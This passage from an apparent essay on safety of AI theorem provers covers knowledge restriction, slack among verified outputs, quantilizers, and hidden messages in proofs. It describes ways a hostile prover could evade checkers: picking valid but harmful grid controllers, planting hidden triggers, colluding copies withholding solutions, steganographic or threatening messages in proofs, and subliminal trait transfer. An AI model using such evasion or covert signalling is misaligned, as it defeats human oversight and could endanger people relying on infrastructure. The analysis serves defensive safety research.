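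Some people also object, correctly, that no system can be completely free of human influence, because even the concepts people use to describe a problem reflect their interests. But the aim of restricting a prover's knowledge is to prevent particular harms, and a harmful plan usually depends on particular facts. Developers can ask whether a prover has those facts without removing all human influence from its training.

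### What the prover's output can reveal about the world

Information theory makes the protection precise. Let X be everything the prover has received: its training data, its rewards, the problem, its own code and anything it has measured on its machine. Let W be a fact about the world, such as the four-digit code that opens a particular door. Let R be a source of random numbers that is independent of X and W together. The prover's output is some function of what it received and the random numbers, Y = f(X, R). Then

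P(Y = y | X = x, W = w) = P(f(x, R) = y) = P(Y = y | X = x).

Once we know the input X that the prover received, the probability of any output Y does not depend on W. Y therefore carries no information about W beyond what X already contained, or I(Y; W | X) = 0.

This is true of every computer program, including a language model that has read the whole internet. Restriction comes in with the next step. The chain rule for mutual information lets us split the information that X and Y jointly carry about W in two ways:

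I(X; W) + I(Y; W | X) = I(Y; W) + I(X; W | Y).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Withholding world knowledge lowers the right-hand side of the inequality. If X is independent of W, then so is Y, however intelligent the prover is, because intelligence is a property of f and the inequality holds for every f.

The probabilities here are those an ideal reasoner would assign before seeing X. A clever prover might notice implications of X that its developers missed, so the developers can't estimate I(X; W) from what they would notice themselves. This is the best reason for withholding far more than seems necessary.

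We can also ask how much harm ignorance prevents. Let h(y, w) be the harm that output y does when the fact is w. A hostile prover that knows W can choose the worst output for each value of W, and causes an expected harm of

E_W[max_y h(y, W)].

A prover whose inputs are independent of W has to choose without knowing it, and can expect to cause at most

max_y E_W[h(y, W)].

For the door code, let the harm be 1 if the output contains the right code and 0 otherwise, and suppose the output has room for only one code. With 10,000 equally likely codes, the first quantity is 1 and the second is 1/10,000. A small leak does limited damage. If everything the prover receives can take only 2ᵇ different values, or b bits, its chance of outputting the right code is at most 2ᵇ/10,000. With three bits, that is at most 8 in 10,000.

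Ignorance therefore protects against targeted harm. Without the relevant facts, a prover could only by chance make a program fail on election day, exploit a bug in a particular operating system or write a message that frightens a particular engineer.

Ignorance of the world does not protect against an output that does harm whatever W is. A program that takes all available memory causes trouble on nearly any computer, and here the two quantities are equal. Accidents also remain possible. A prover that knows nothing about infusion pumps can write a routine that meets its specification but runs so slowly that the pump's alarm sounds too late. h can depend on W even when Y does not, so an ignorant prover may do serious damage that it cannot foresee.

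### How world knowledge leaks in

The inequality is reassuring only to the extent that X contains little about W. People write formal mathematics, and the names in its libraries come from human languages. Replacing those names can reduce a prover's accuracy. Even the three models with no significant loss of accuracy in Li's renaming test, described earlier, may have lost a little, since there were only five runs at each level and GPT-5's result (p = 0.086) was not far from the usual threshold of 0.05. Li also found that partly scrambled names sometimes reduced accuracy more than completely random ones, perhaps because fragments of familiar words are misleading. Anyone who hides names from a prover should therefore replace them completely.

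Even when names are replaced with random ones, a prover can still see which theorems people chose. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. For instance, if thousands of problems concern whole numbers below 2³², a prover could infer something about its users' computers. A prover that invents its own training problems avoids this leak during training, but people will eventually submit their own problems, which can reveal the same kind of information.

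The checker's feedback can also teach the prover about the world. Each verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" carries at most one bit, and if the checker is sound, that bit is only about mathematics. But a faulty checker's verdicts reveal its faults, so a prover trained only on Lean could still learn the "apply?" trick. A restricted prover's ignorance therefore depends partly on a sound checker. Time limits also reveal how fast the machine runs, unless developers limit computing steps instead of seconds.

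People who want a real-world system verified have to give the prover part of a world model. For an infusion pump, that model may include the lethal doses. They can still withhold the hospital's name, the date and the make of the pump's processor. The prover would then have most of the knowledge it needs to cause harm in general, but little that would help it choose a victim or a moment.

The least obvious leak comes from how the developers choose among provers. Suppose they train 1,024 provers, none of which has any information about people, and keep the one whose programs reviewers like best. R is then no longer independent of W, because the developers have used the reviewers' tastes to select among random numbers. A choice among n provers adds at most log₂ n bits, so this one adds at most 10, and ten such rounds add at most 100. With enough rounds, this could favour provers whose programs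 mislead reviewers, even though none of the provers ever saw a review.

Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They expect it to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people while it works. The limit on how much information ratings can convey supports this, since a yes-or-no rating on each of a million outputs conveys at most a million bits. Developers can also avoid most of the leak by choosing provers by how many theorems they prove within a fixed number of steps, without reading anything the provers wrote.

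### The dispute over training from no data

Some people would remove nearly all of these leaks by giving the prover no human data at all. In an online argument, one participant proposed training it the way DeepMind trained MuZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and asked whether anyone thought it would derive the physical world from the axioms of arithmetic. Another agreed and thought developers could add programming to the training if they removed variable names and anything else that hinted at the physical universe. Neither thought the prover would need superhuman powers of deduction to be useful, because it only had to be a slightly superhuman mathematical assistant.

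Their opponent replied that nobody knows how to secure a computer even against human attackers, let alone against a superhuman one already running on it. The opponent argued that an AI doesn't need to know how to snowboard to break out of its software and infect the machine of the developer who logs in to debug it. The opponent also doubted that researchers would spend millions of dollars on a training run and measure only whether the AI's proofs were correct. And if people wanted to understand the proofs, the AI would have to send them much more information than yes-or-no answers.

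Breaking into an operating system requires facts about that system, so for a prover trained from axioms alone, this risk depends on what it can discover while running. The opponent has a stronger argument about how researchers would behave. Researchers will want to inspect the prover, compare versions of it and fix it, and each of these is another way for information about people and computers to reach it.

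The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The participant who had suggested adding programming conceded that a mathematical AI probably couldn't save the world from more dangerous AIs. The remaining claim was that an AI confined to mathematics can be more capable, at the same level of risk, than one that knows about computers and people. How useful that advantage is depends on how capable such an AI can become.

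### Provers trained without human proofs

A prover trained without any human-written text can be very capable at plane geometry. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine that applies rules of deduction. They generated nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises, had the engine derive what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the premises it needed. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs. They trained the language model from scratch on these, so its training data included no human-written text.

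The model mainly suggests extra points, such as the midpoint of a side, because many geometry proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention, and the engine can't add one itself. About nine million of the generated proofs contained such points, and the model got additional training on these. To solve a problem, the engine works until it can deduce nothing more, the model adds a point, and the engine continues from there.

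AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best earlier method had solved 10. Its deduction engine solved 14 alone and 18 with rules of thumb written by people. Suggestions from GPT-4, which was trained on a large part of the internet, raised the engine's score by one problem, to 15. AlphaGeometry's own language model, trained only on generated geometry, raised it by eleven. This shows that a prover can become very good at a narrow subject without general knowledge. It doesn't show that general knowledge is useless, because GPT-4 had no special training in geometry and is now an old model.

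People did put a lot of knowledge into the rest of the system by designing its geometric language, its rules of deduction and the constructions it uses to generate problems, such as taking the centre of gravity of a triangle. The language excludes geometric inequalities and could express only 75% of the olympiad geometry problems that Trinh and colleagues considered. The method also needs an engine that can generate proofs with little computation, and most of mathematics has no comparable engine.

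Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, tried to do without such an engine. Their system, Minimo, starts with random settings and the axioms of one subject: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It makes up conjectures and tries to prove them. Since an untrained model would mostly write nonsense, the software lets it choose only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. Minimo proved only 10% to 20% of its first conjectures, but even a failed search usually proves something along the way. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may arrive at 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo treats that result as if it had been the goal and learns from the steps that led there. Without learning from failed searches in this way, it ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

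After five rounds of 200 conjectures each, Minimo was better at solving problems written by humans that it had never trained on: 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, the source of the exercises in Li's test. Only the final version proved that Sx + y = S(x + y), which requires induction and mirrors an addition axiom given earlier.

This is still very elementary. In group theory, the average proof of a conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. Minimo can't save a theorem and use it in later proofs, and proofs without such lemmas can be exponentially longer. It therefore makes its conjectures harder mainly by making them more convoluted. The group theory conjecture with the longest proof was the uninteresting statement that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the element that leaves everything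 unchanged.

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, gave their prover a way to save lemmas. It works only in propositional logic, with three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and X → Y. Two of the axioms are A → (B → A) and (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)). Proving even A → A takes five moves:

1. A → ((B → A) → A), from the first axiom.
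2. (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)), from the second axiom.
3. (A → (B → A)) → (A → A), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A → (B → A), from the first axiom.
5. A → A, from lines 4 and 3.

The prover makes at most seven moves in each attempt. Whenever it reaches a theorem, it learns from the moves that led there and adds the theorem to its list of goals. After each long stretch of training, the software looks for theorems that are not special cases of others and that the prover has trouble proving again. It keeps the best of these as lemmas, which the prover can use as single moves, so a seven-move proof can replace a much longer one. Over six stretches, or about 1.2 million attempts, the prover found tens of thousands of theorems, and 38 were kept as lemmas.

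Its discoveries included 30% of a set of 30 problems based on Kleene's book. GPT-5, a general model from 2025, proved about 23% in the same system at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison was uneven because GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, and Ota and colleagues don't claim that their prover is better in general. GPT-5 did better when they put the 38 lemmas in its instructions, and it then proved A → (¬A → B), which it had failed to prove without them. A restricted prover can therefore contribute to mathematics that a more knowledgeable system finishes.

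### The gap to provers with broader training

The provers that solve hard competition problems in Lean start with far more human knowledge, even when their makers describe the training as self-play. Dong and Ma's STP invents conjectures and proves them, as Minimo does, but it was built on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in Lean and on Llemma, a language model for mathematics, in the proof language Isabelle. It also received examples from human proof libraries before self-play began, so it is not a restricted prover. AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, is not restricted either. Its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess from the rules alone, but it first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text. It then learned from about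 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs and about 80 million formal problems that a version of Google's Gemini had translated from human ones.

Hubert and colleagues explain that they needed so many problems because mathematics has no single starting position. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a system that plays itself will eventually meet the positions that matter. A prover instead needs a varied supply of statements to work on. Without one, a system can end up with convoluted conjectures, as Minimo did.

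The results are much stronger. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 olympiad, including the hardest in the competition, after about 80,000 processor-days of reinforcement learning. STP solved 65.0% of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, and 8 of 644 problems on the harder PutnamBench. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly available prover that solved 93.0% of miniF2F and 93 of 672 problems on PutnamBench. Its training problems came largely from collections that people had written in ordinary language, and other language models helped to translate them and produce variants.

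Neither Poesia and colleagues nor Ota and colleagues tested their provers on competition problems, so the exact size of the gap is unknown. It is obviously large, but ignorance of the world is not the only cause. Minimo attempted 1,000 conjectures in each subject, while STP generated 3.6 million in its main Lean run. Ota and colleagues used a tiny neural network, whereas AlphaProof's has three billion adjustable values. AlphaGeometry, which had plenty of training examples and a good engine, approached the level of an average olympiad gold medallist without world knowledge.

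AlphaProof is fairly close to the partly restricted agent that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, because the first stage of its training used code and mathematics rather than general text. It may therefore know little about hospitals but a great deal about computers.

A stricter compromise would be to train a network from scratch on tens of millions of formal problems, with every name replaced by a random string. The prover would then have the variety of problems that Minimo lacked, and would learn about people only from the problems they chose. None of these teams tried this, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from missing world knowledge and how much from a shortage of good problems and computing power.

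## Choice among many valid outputs

A restricted prover that is weaker than its rivals may still be worth using if its ignorance prevents harm that checking allows. Many outputs could pass the same check, and a prover could choose one of them in order to do harm. Premise 4 of the redundancy argument, that any output that meets the specification is acceptable, rules this out. Here we assume that the specification is correct, meaning that people want everything it requires, and ask what a prover could do with the choices the specification leaves open.

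These choices are the slack mentioned earlier, which we can measure in bits. If N different outputs meet the specification, whoever picks one has up to log₂ N bits of choice. The effective amount of choice may be smaller, because programs that differ only in variable names count as different outputs but do the same thing.

The number of bits limits how much worse a hostile choice can be than a random one. Let h(y) be the harm that output y does, which is never below zero, and let h̄ be the average harm over all N valid outputs. Together the outputs do N × h̄ of harm, and no single output can do more than that total. So if s = log₂ N is the slack in bits,

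max h(y) ≤ N × h̄ = 2ˢ × h̄.

The worst choice is at most twice as harmful as a random choice is on average when there is one bit of slack, but it can be about a million times as harmful when there are 20 bits.

The prover's freedom to choose among valid outputs matters only if people use the output. It does no harm in a proof that people discard unread after checking, but people use programs, chip designs and policies. Tegmark wants them to run verified programs written by an AI instead of running the AI itself. He accepts that both the code and the proof may be too long to read, in which case the prover's choices take effect without anyone having looked at them.

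### A power-grid controller with 20 open decisions

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that verified AI systems will protect infrastructure, including power grids. Suppose a utility wants a program to control a regional grid. The specification requires that, according to a mathematical model of the grid, the chance of a general blackout in any year stays below 1 in 1,000. When supply runs short, the program may briefly disconnect some districts to prevent a blackout. The prover writes the program and proves that it meets the specification.

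Suppose also that the districts come in 20 pairs, and that for each pair the controller must set which district loses power first. Either order keeps the chance of a blackout below the limit, so the specification leaves all 20 decisions open. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 valid controllers, and the slack is 20 bits.

In each pair, one district contains something people badly need in a power cut, such as a hospital or a water pumping station. An informed prover trying to do harm can identify that district, and it writes a controller that disconnects it first in all 20 pairs. The checker correctly accepts the controller because the chance of a blackout is as low as the specification requires.

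A restricted prover doesn't know which districts matter. As the previous section showed, its choices can't depend on information about the world that it never received. On average it will disconnect the wrong district first in 10 pairs, as tossing coins would. Its habits could still produce an unlucky pattern, for example if it always disconnects the first district in each pair and the utility happened to list the more important one first. The utility can prevent this by shuffling the list.

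The proof is about a particular grid, though, so the prover needs a model of that grid, including the demand in each district. Demand that stays steady all night may indicate a hospital. Suppose, pessimistically, that the model lets a restricted prover identify the more important district in 12 of the 20 pairs. The prover has to guess the other 8, and on average gets 4 of them right.

| Prover | Important districts cut first, on average | Chance of cutting all 20 first |
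|---|---|---|
| Informed and hostile | 20 of 20 | 1 |
| Restricted, with the grid model, and hostile | 16 of 20 | 1 in 256 |
| Restricted, without any facts about the districts | 10 of 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

How much it helps to keep the prover ignorant depends on how the harm from wrong decisions adds up. If each wrong decision does the same amount of damage, an informed prover does only twice as much damage as coin tosses would. If a disaster happens only when all 20 decisions are wrong, perhaps because the region's hospitals can take each other's patients until all of them lose power, an informed prover is about a million times as likely to cause one as coin tosses are.

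The restricted prover with the grid model is probably safer than the table suggests. If it has trained only on mathematics, it has no reason to connect steady demand with sick people. But even without knowing what electricity is for, it could work out from the model alone which rules leave the most demand unmet and choose those, which would hurt people whatever the districts contain.

### How much verified programs differ in practice

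The grid example assumes a hostile prover, but provers with no hostile purpose also write verified programs that differ greatly in ways their specifications don't cover. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) translated 250 programming competition problems into the language Dafny, with a formal specification for each. An AI agent had up to 20 attempts to write a program that passed the verifier. It succeeded on 75 of the 100 easy problems and 52 of the 100 medium ones.

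The team then converted these 127 programs to Python and ran the competitions' original tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 took too long and 6 used too much memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer, as the proofs had guaranteed. So 70% of the verified programs fell short of the competitions' standards because of running time or memory use, which the specifications didn't cover.

Part of the slowness came from the conversion, because Dafny's versions of some data structures run slowly in Python. But Breen and colleagues also point out that an agent can choose a program that is easy to verify even if it is inefficient. The prover's choice then leans towards whatever makes the proof easy, which isn't guaranteed to be good for users.

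Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, found a similar problem with 77 textbook algorithms. Two of these, bubble sort and merge sort, meet the same specification because both put a list in order. For a list of a million items, though, bubble sort may need about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. The researchers so used a language model to judge whether each verified program was the algorithm they had asked for. In Dafny, 43 of the 77 programs by Google's Gemini-3 Flash passed the verifier, but the judge found the requested algorithm in only 31 of them.

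Not all of the 12 rejected programs show slack. Some models cheated, for instance by assuming a contradiction. Others wrote a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a method for tracking which items belong to the same group that left out the usual shortcut for speeding up later lookups. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many failures there were of each kind.

Neither team counted how many different programs would have passed, so we can't state in bits how much choice remained. They also didn't test a prover that was trying to do harm. But their results show that programs proven to give correct answers can still differ very widely in speed and memory use.

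### Sampling from a harmless source

Slack would be less of a problem if the outputs came from a source that rarely produced anything harmful. Call an output bad if it does serious harm that the specification doesn't cover. Suppose people draw outputs at random from the source and keep one that passes the check. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(bad | valid) = P(bad and valid) / P(valid) ≤ P(bad) / P(valid).

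The inequality holds because an output can't be both bad and valid more often than it is bad.

For the grid, the source could be a simple program, written by engineers, that assembles controllers at random from standard parts. Suppose that one in a million of these controllers meets the specification and one in a trillion is bad. A controller that passes is then bad with probability at most

10⁻¹² / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶,

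or one in a million. The bound allows for the worst case, in which every bad controller is also valid. It becomes weaker as the specification becomes harder to meet. If only one controller in a trillion passed, the bound would be 1, which is no protection.

The inequality also holds when a hostile prover supplies the outputs, but then it is useless. If the prover can find even one bad controller that will pass, however rare such controllers are among the valid ones, it can submit that one every time. P(bad) and P(valid) are then both 1, and so is the bound.

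People can still use an untrusted prover if it doesn't design the controllers. Engineers draw controllers from the trusted source, and the prover only tries to prove that each one meets the specification. A hostile prover might withhold proofs until a bad controller comes up. But if the engineers stop after ten million draws, the chance that any of them is bad is at most 10⁷ × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 100,000, whatever the prover knows and however it behaves.

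Drawing programs at random takes too many attempts. In the example, the engineers need about a million draws to get one valid controller, and real programs are much harder to find by chance. If meeting the specification fixes 200 bits of a program, random drawing takes about 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, attempts. People want a capable prover because it avoids this search.

### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor and described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), is one compromise between drawing at random and letting an AI choose freely. It ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the best fraction q. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. The distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them.

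The guarantee rests on a lemma that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states formally. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Cutting off the lower part of the distribution can raise the probability of what remains by a factor of 1/q at most. If we multiply both sides by the harm c(a), which is never negative, and add up over all actions, we get

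Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

The sampling bound for controllers is a special case. Let a controller's usefulness be 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the fraction of controllers that are valid. The best fraction q is then exactly the set of valid controllers, and the quantilizer picks one of them at random. With q = 10⁻⁶, the factor 1/q is a million, or about 20 bits of selection.

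Carey shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the hidden effects an action can have. If the hidden benefits are limited, no other strategy has a better guarantee. If both the benefits and the harms are unlimited, quantilizers have no guarantee. A few actions with enormous hidden benefits could make the trusted distribution look acceptable on average despite enormous harms, and the quantilizer might leave out the beneficial actions. Counting only harms avoids this problem for the controllers.

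Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. A system trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the true measure than systems that maximised the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. Even there, the guarantee didn't strictly cover the learned systems, because they only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

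A quantilizer is only as safe as its trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably fine even if nobody has inspected it. But the paper also raises the problem of where trusted distributions come from. Engineers could build one for grid controllers from existing designs. They couldn't simply use the output of a large language model, because that would mean trusting an AI whose aims nobody can vouch for.

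*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the general idea of making an AI optimise less strongly, on the grounds that it would sacrifice too much performance for the safety gained. This objection is weaker when a checker has already established most of what people want, because choosing at random among valid outputs then only has to address what the checker doesn't cover. The objection still applies fully when valid outputs are so rare that only a powerful search can find them.

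### Tightening the specification

The obvious remedy is to specify more. A new requirement that excludes half of the valid outputs removes one bit of slack, so 20 such requirements could settle all 20 decisions in the grid example. The utility could require that hospitals lose power last, which would prevent the harm directly, whatever the prover knows. Where people know what to ask for, this works better than restricting the prover's knowledge, because an ignorant prover still cuts off half the hospitals first.

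People often don't know what they have left out of a specification, and a successful proof won't reveal it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that, in verification generally, a specification can be enough to verify one program and still admit others that behave wrongly. Zhao and colleagues tested some of their hardest specifications by removing one clause at a time and showing that each removal let in unwanted behaviour. For instance, without the clause that a sorted list must contain the same items as the original, a program could return any sorted list. This test shows that each clause rules out some unwanted behaviour, but it can't reveal a missing clause that nobody thought of.

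Extra requirements also make proofs harder. Breen and colleagues could have required each program to finish within a certain number of steps, but the agent would then have had to prove that it met the limit, and it solved only 28% of the hard problems even without this requirement.

A specification that uses probabilities gives the prover a subtler kind of choice. The grid specification allows a blackout with a chance of just under 1 in 1,000 a year, and the prover can choose which events cause one. It could write a controller that fails only when ten meters show one particular combination of readings, which has a probability of 1 in 2,000 in the model. This controller would meet the specification, but anyone who can tamper with those meters could black out the region at will, and an informed prover could pick meters that are easy to reach.

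Dalrymple and colleagues propose a technique for modelling human behaviour that would also help here. The world model lists what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to cover every possibility. If the utility treats the meter readings this way, the controller with the hidden trigger fails the check. But the utility has to know which readings an outsider could influence, and a proof that covers every possibility may be impossible to find for a controller that is reasonable in practice.

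### Comparing several runs

Some requirements concern how different runs of a program compare, so no single run can violate them. Computer scientists call these hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow them in safety specifications. The best-known example is non-interference, which requires two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ.

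The utility could use the same idea against hidden triggers. Let f(x, d) be what the controller does when the readings so far are x and the date is d. The specification could require

f(x, d) = f(x, d′) for all x, d and d′.

A controller that works normally until election day and then cuts off certain districts violates this condition, because two runs with the same readings but different dates produce different outputs. A specification that only limited the number of disconnections in each run might allow this controller.

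This works only for inputs the controller can do without. Leaving out the date is easy, but the readings may reveal it anyway, since demand on a public holiday differs from demand on a working day. The condition also has no effect on the 20 open decisions, since a rule that always cuts off the hospital's district first, for example, doesn't depend on the date.

A symmetry requirement comes closer to ruling out favouritism. If two districts exchange all their readings, the controller must exchange its treatment of them, so the prover can't favour a district just because of where it is. But when both districts have the same readings and one of them must lose power, no deterministic controller can meet the requirement. Someone has to break the tie, either at random or by using a fact such as the location of the hospital.

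### Canonical and random choice

If people can't specify everything that matters, they can try to stop the prover from making the remaining choices. One way is to require a canonical output, such as the shortest valid one, with ties broken alphabetically, so that only one output is acceptable.

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposes a way to get a solution from a hostile AI without letting it choose which one. A filter checks each answer and shows people only whether the AI found a valid solution, always after the same amount of time. People ask a series of separate AIs for a solution of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until one of them finds one. They then ask for a solution of that length that begins with 0, or failing that with 1, and fix the remaining digits in the same way. They reward each AI that finds a solution and destroy each one that doesn't.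 If every AI does its best, the result is the shortest solution they can find, without any of them having chosen it.

Christiano also describes a faster method, in which people add random constraints that each rule out half of all possible solutions. If there are N valid solutions, k constraints leave about N/2ᵏ of them, so leaving about one takes log₂ N constraints, the same number as the slack in bits. For the grid's 1,048,576 controllers, that means 20 constraints. One controller survives on average, but there is a chance of about 37% that none survives, 37% that exactly one does, and 26% that the prover still has two or more to choose from. If none survives, people can draw new constraints.

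Commenters on the post pointed out that the filter can confirm that a solution is valid, but not that an AI which reports failure has really failed. Several AIs could independently decide to withhold short solutions so that a later AI could supply a longer, harmful one. Christiano at first replied that each AI would care too much about its own reward to do this, but he later concluded that the scheme doesn't work.

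One commenter suggested requiring a proof that the solution is the shortest. Christiano answered that a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a century but probably couldn't prove that they had found its shortest proof. In principle one can check every shorter string, but there are usually far too many. Requiring a single canonical output is practical only when the alternatives are few or easy to order.

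The shortest output may also be poor. Bubble sort usually takes fewer lines than merge sort, and a controller without safety margins is shorter than one with them. People would also have to fix the programming language and libraries in advance, because a prover that could add to the libraries could make its chosen program the shortest.

Random choice is easier to arrange, but it works only if people control what they are choosing from. Suppose 100 of the 1,048,576 valid controllers are bad. If the utility asks for 1,000 different controllers and picks one at random, a hostile prover can include all 100 bad ones, so the risk of picking a bad one is 10%. That risk falls to about 1 in 10,000 only if the prover has to submit every valid controller. In general, with M submissions and b bad controllers, the risk can be as high as b/M, or 1 if b is at least M. The submissions also have to differ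 in what they do, or the prover could submit 1,000 copies of one bad controller with different variable names.

A much simpler method works for decisions that people have already identified. The utility can ask for a controller with 20 switches and a single proof that it meets the specification however the switches are set. Engineers then set the switches, using what they know about the hospitals and tossing coins where they know nothing. This removes all 20 bits of choice from the prover, so these decisions give no reason to restrict what it knows. The method doesn't address choices that nobody noticed, such as how the code responds to an unusual pair of readings.

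### When slack is harmless

Someone who thinks restriction is redundant can correctly reply that none of these remedies is necessary if the specification covers everything that matters. A million valid controllers would then differ only in unimportant ways, so it would not matter which one a hostile prover chose. A large number of valid outputs is therefore not dangerous in itself.

The reply is plausible for a sorting routine on an isolated machine. The specification can fix the output exactly, limit time and memory, and forbid access to anything else. The prover can still choose the order in which the routine compares items, but that choice seems harmless. The reply is also fairly plausible for translating C programs into Rust. The old program serves as an unusually tight specification, because it settles many details that nobody would have thought to write down.

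It is much less plausible for a power grid, where the prover's choices affect people differently depending on where they live and what they need. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules about a few properties are at level 3, and only level 7 covers everything that people might want in every context. They also warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it when a capable system optimises for the stand-in.

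How complete a specification needs to be depends on how a controller is chosen from the valid ones. If one valid controller in a million is harmful, the specification is good enough for a random choice but gives no protection against a hostile prover that can recognise the harmful one. A prover with restricted knowledge of the world is nearly as safe as a random choice if recognising the harmful controller requires knowing which district has the hospital, but if the harm can be identified from the grid's equations, it can find that controller as easily as an unrestricted prover.

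## Hidden messages in valid proofs

A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the checker accepts all of them, so the prover can choose which one to deliver. That choice matters only if a person or another AI reads the proof, because a proof does nothing by itself. This differs from a grid controller, which affects people as soon as it runs, even if nobody reads it.

The proof that one plus one is two combined two lines that did not depend on each other. They could come in either order, so the prover could use the order to send a reader one bit of information unrelated to arithmetic. In general, a choice among N valid proofs that a reader can tell apart can carry up to log₂ N bits. A proof that rests on 20 independent lemmas (intermediate theorems) can list them in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The choice of order can therefore carry 61 bits, enough to spell a 12-letter word. The prover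 can also choose another method, add unnecessary steps, name variables as it likes, and write any text in a Lean file's comments.

### What a hidden message needs

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that has another, legitimate purpose. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces its open scientific study to Simmons, who described it in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their letters go through a warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything in code. They have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

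Simmons's real concern was arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but not their locations. Each side needed to know whether the other's device could secretly send the locations along with the number. A prover's proof raises the same problem, since people want to learn that the theorem holds, but the proof may also contain other information that a reader could extract.

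A hidden message requires a sender, a reader, a code they share and a purpose. Anderson showed that the sender and reader need not agree on a secret in advance, but without one the sender has to know the reader's encryption key. Either way, the sender has to know something about the reader.

The most obvious target for a hidden message is a person studying the proof. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano warns that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain a threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence. An unsuspecting mathematician hasn't agreed to any code, so the threat would have to be in a language she already knows, which makes it easy to find and remove. The prover would also have to know that language, that people read proofs, and what they fear, none of which a restricted prover knows.

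Restricting what a prover knows about the world gives less protection if the reader of its proofs is an accomplice. Someone who helped train the prover could have taught it a code, which it could then use in a published proof to leak confidential parts of the program it was verifying. The secret is in the problem the prover is given, so the prover doesn't need to know anything else about the world.

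Another copy of the prover is a more worrying reader, because two copies may share a code without having agreed on one. If one copy uses an arrangement of lemmas to convey a message, the other may decode it by working out what it would have meant by the same arrangement. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that separate AIs could coordinate without contact by finding Schelling points, which are options that each party picks because it expects the others to pick them. Coordinating this way doesn't require knowledge of people or computers.

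However, a restricted copy has little information to pass to another. It has none about the outside world, and if it shared a useful lemma, that would be welcome. The main exception is a way to exploit a fault in the checker, such as the "apply?" trick, which one copy could pass to others. Operators can prevent this by not showing one copy another's proofs, since a prover needs only the statement of an earlier theorem to build on it.

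The last reader is a later model that trains on the proofs. Developers often train models on accepted proofs, and Dong and Ma's STP trains on its own. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) starts from theorems with checked Lean proofs and uses a language model to reconstruct a plan for each proof in plain language. The checker does not verify these plans. Even when developers reuse only the proofs, one model might unintentionally pass its traits to another, as experiments with other kinds of data suggest.

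### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the standard experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and separators. A "student" model, which never saw the instruction about the animal, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The researchers then asked the student 50 questions 100 times each, including what its favourite animal was. Students sometimes picked up the teacher's preference.

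In the original experiments, this happened only between models built on the same base model. A love of owls passed between such models but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026).

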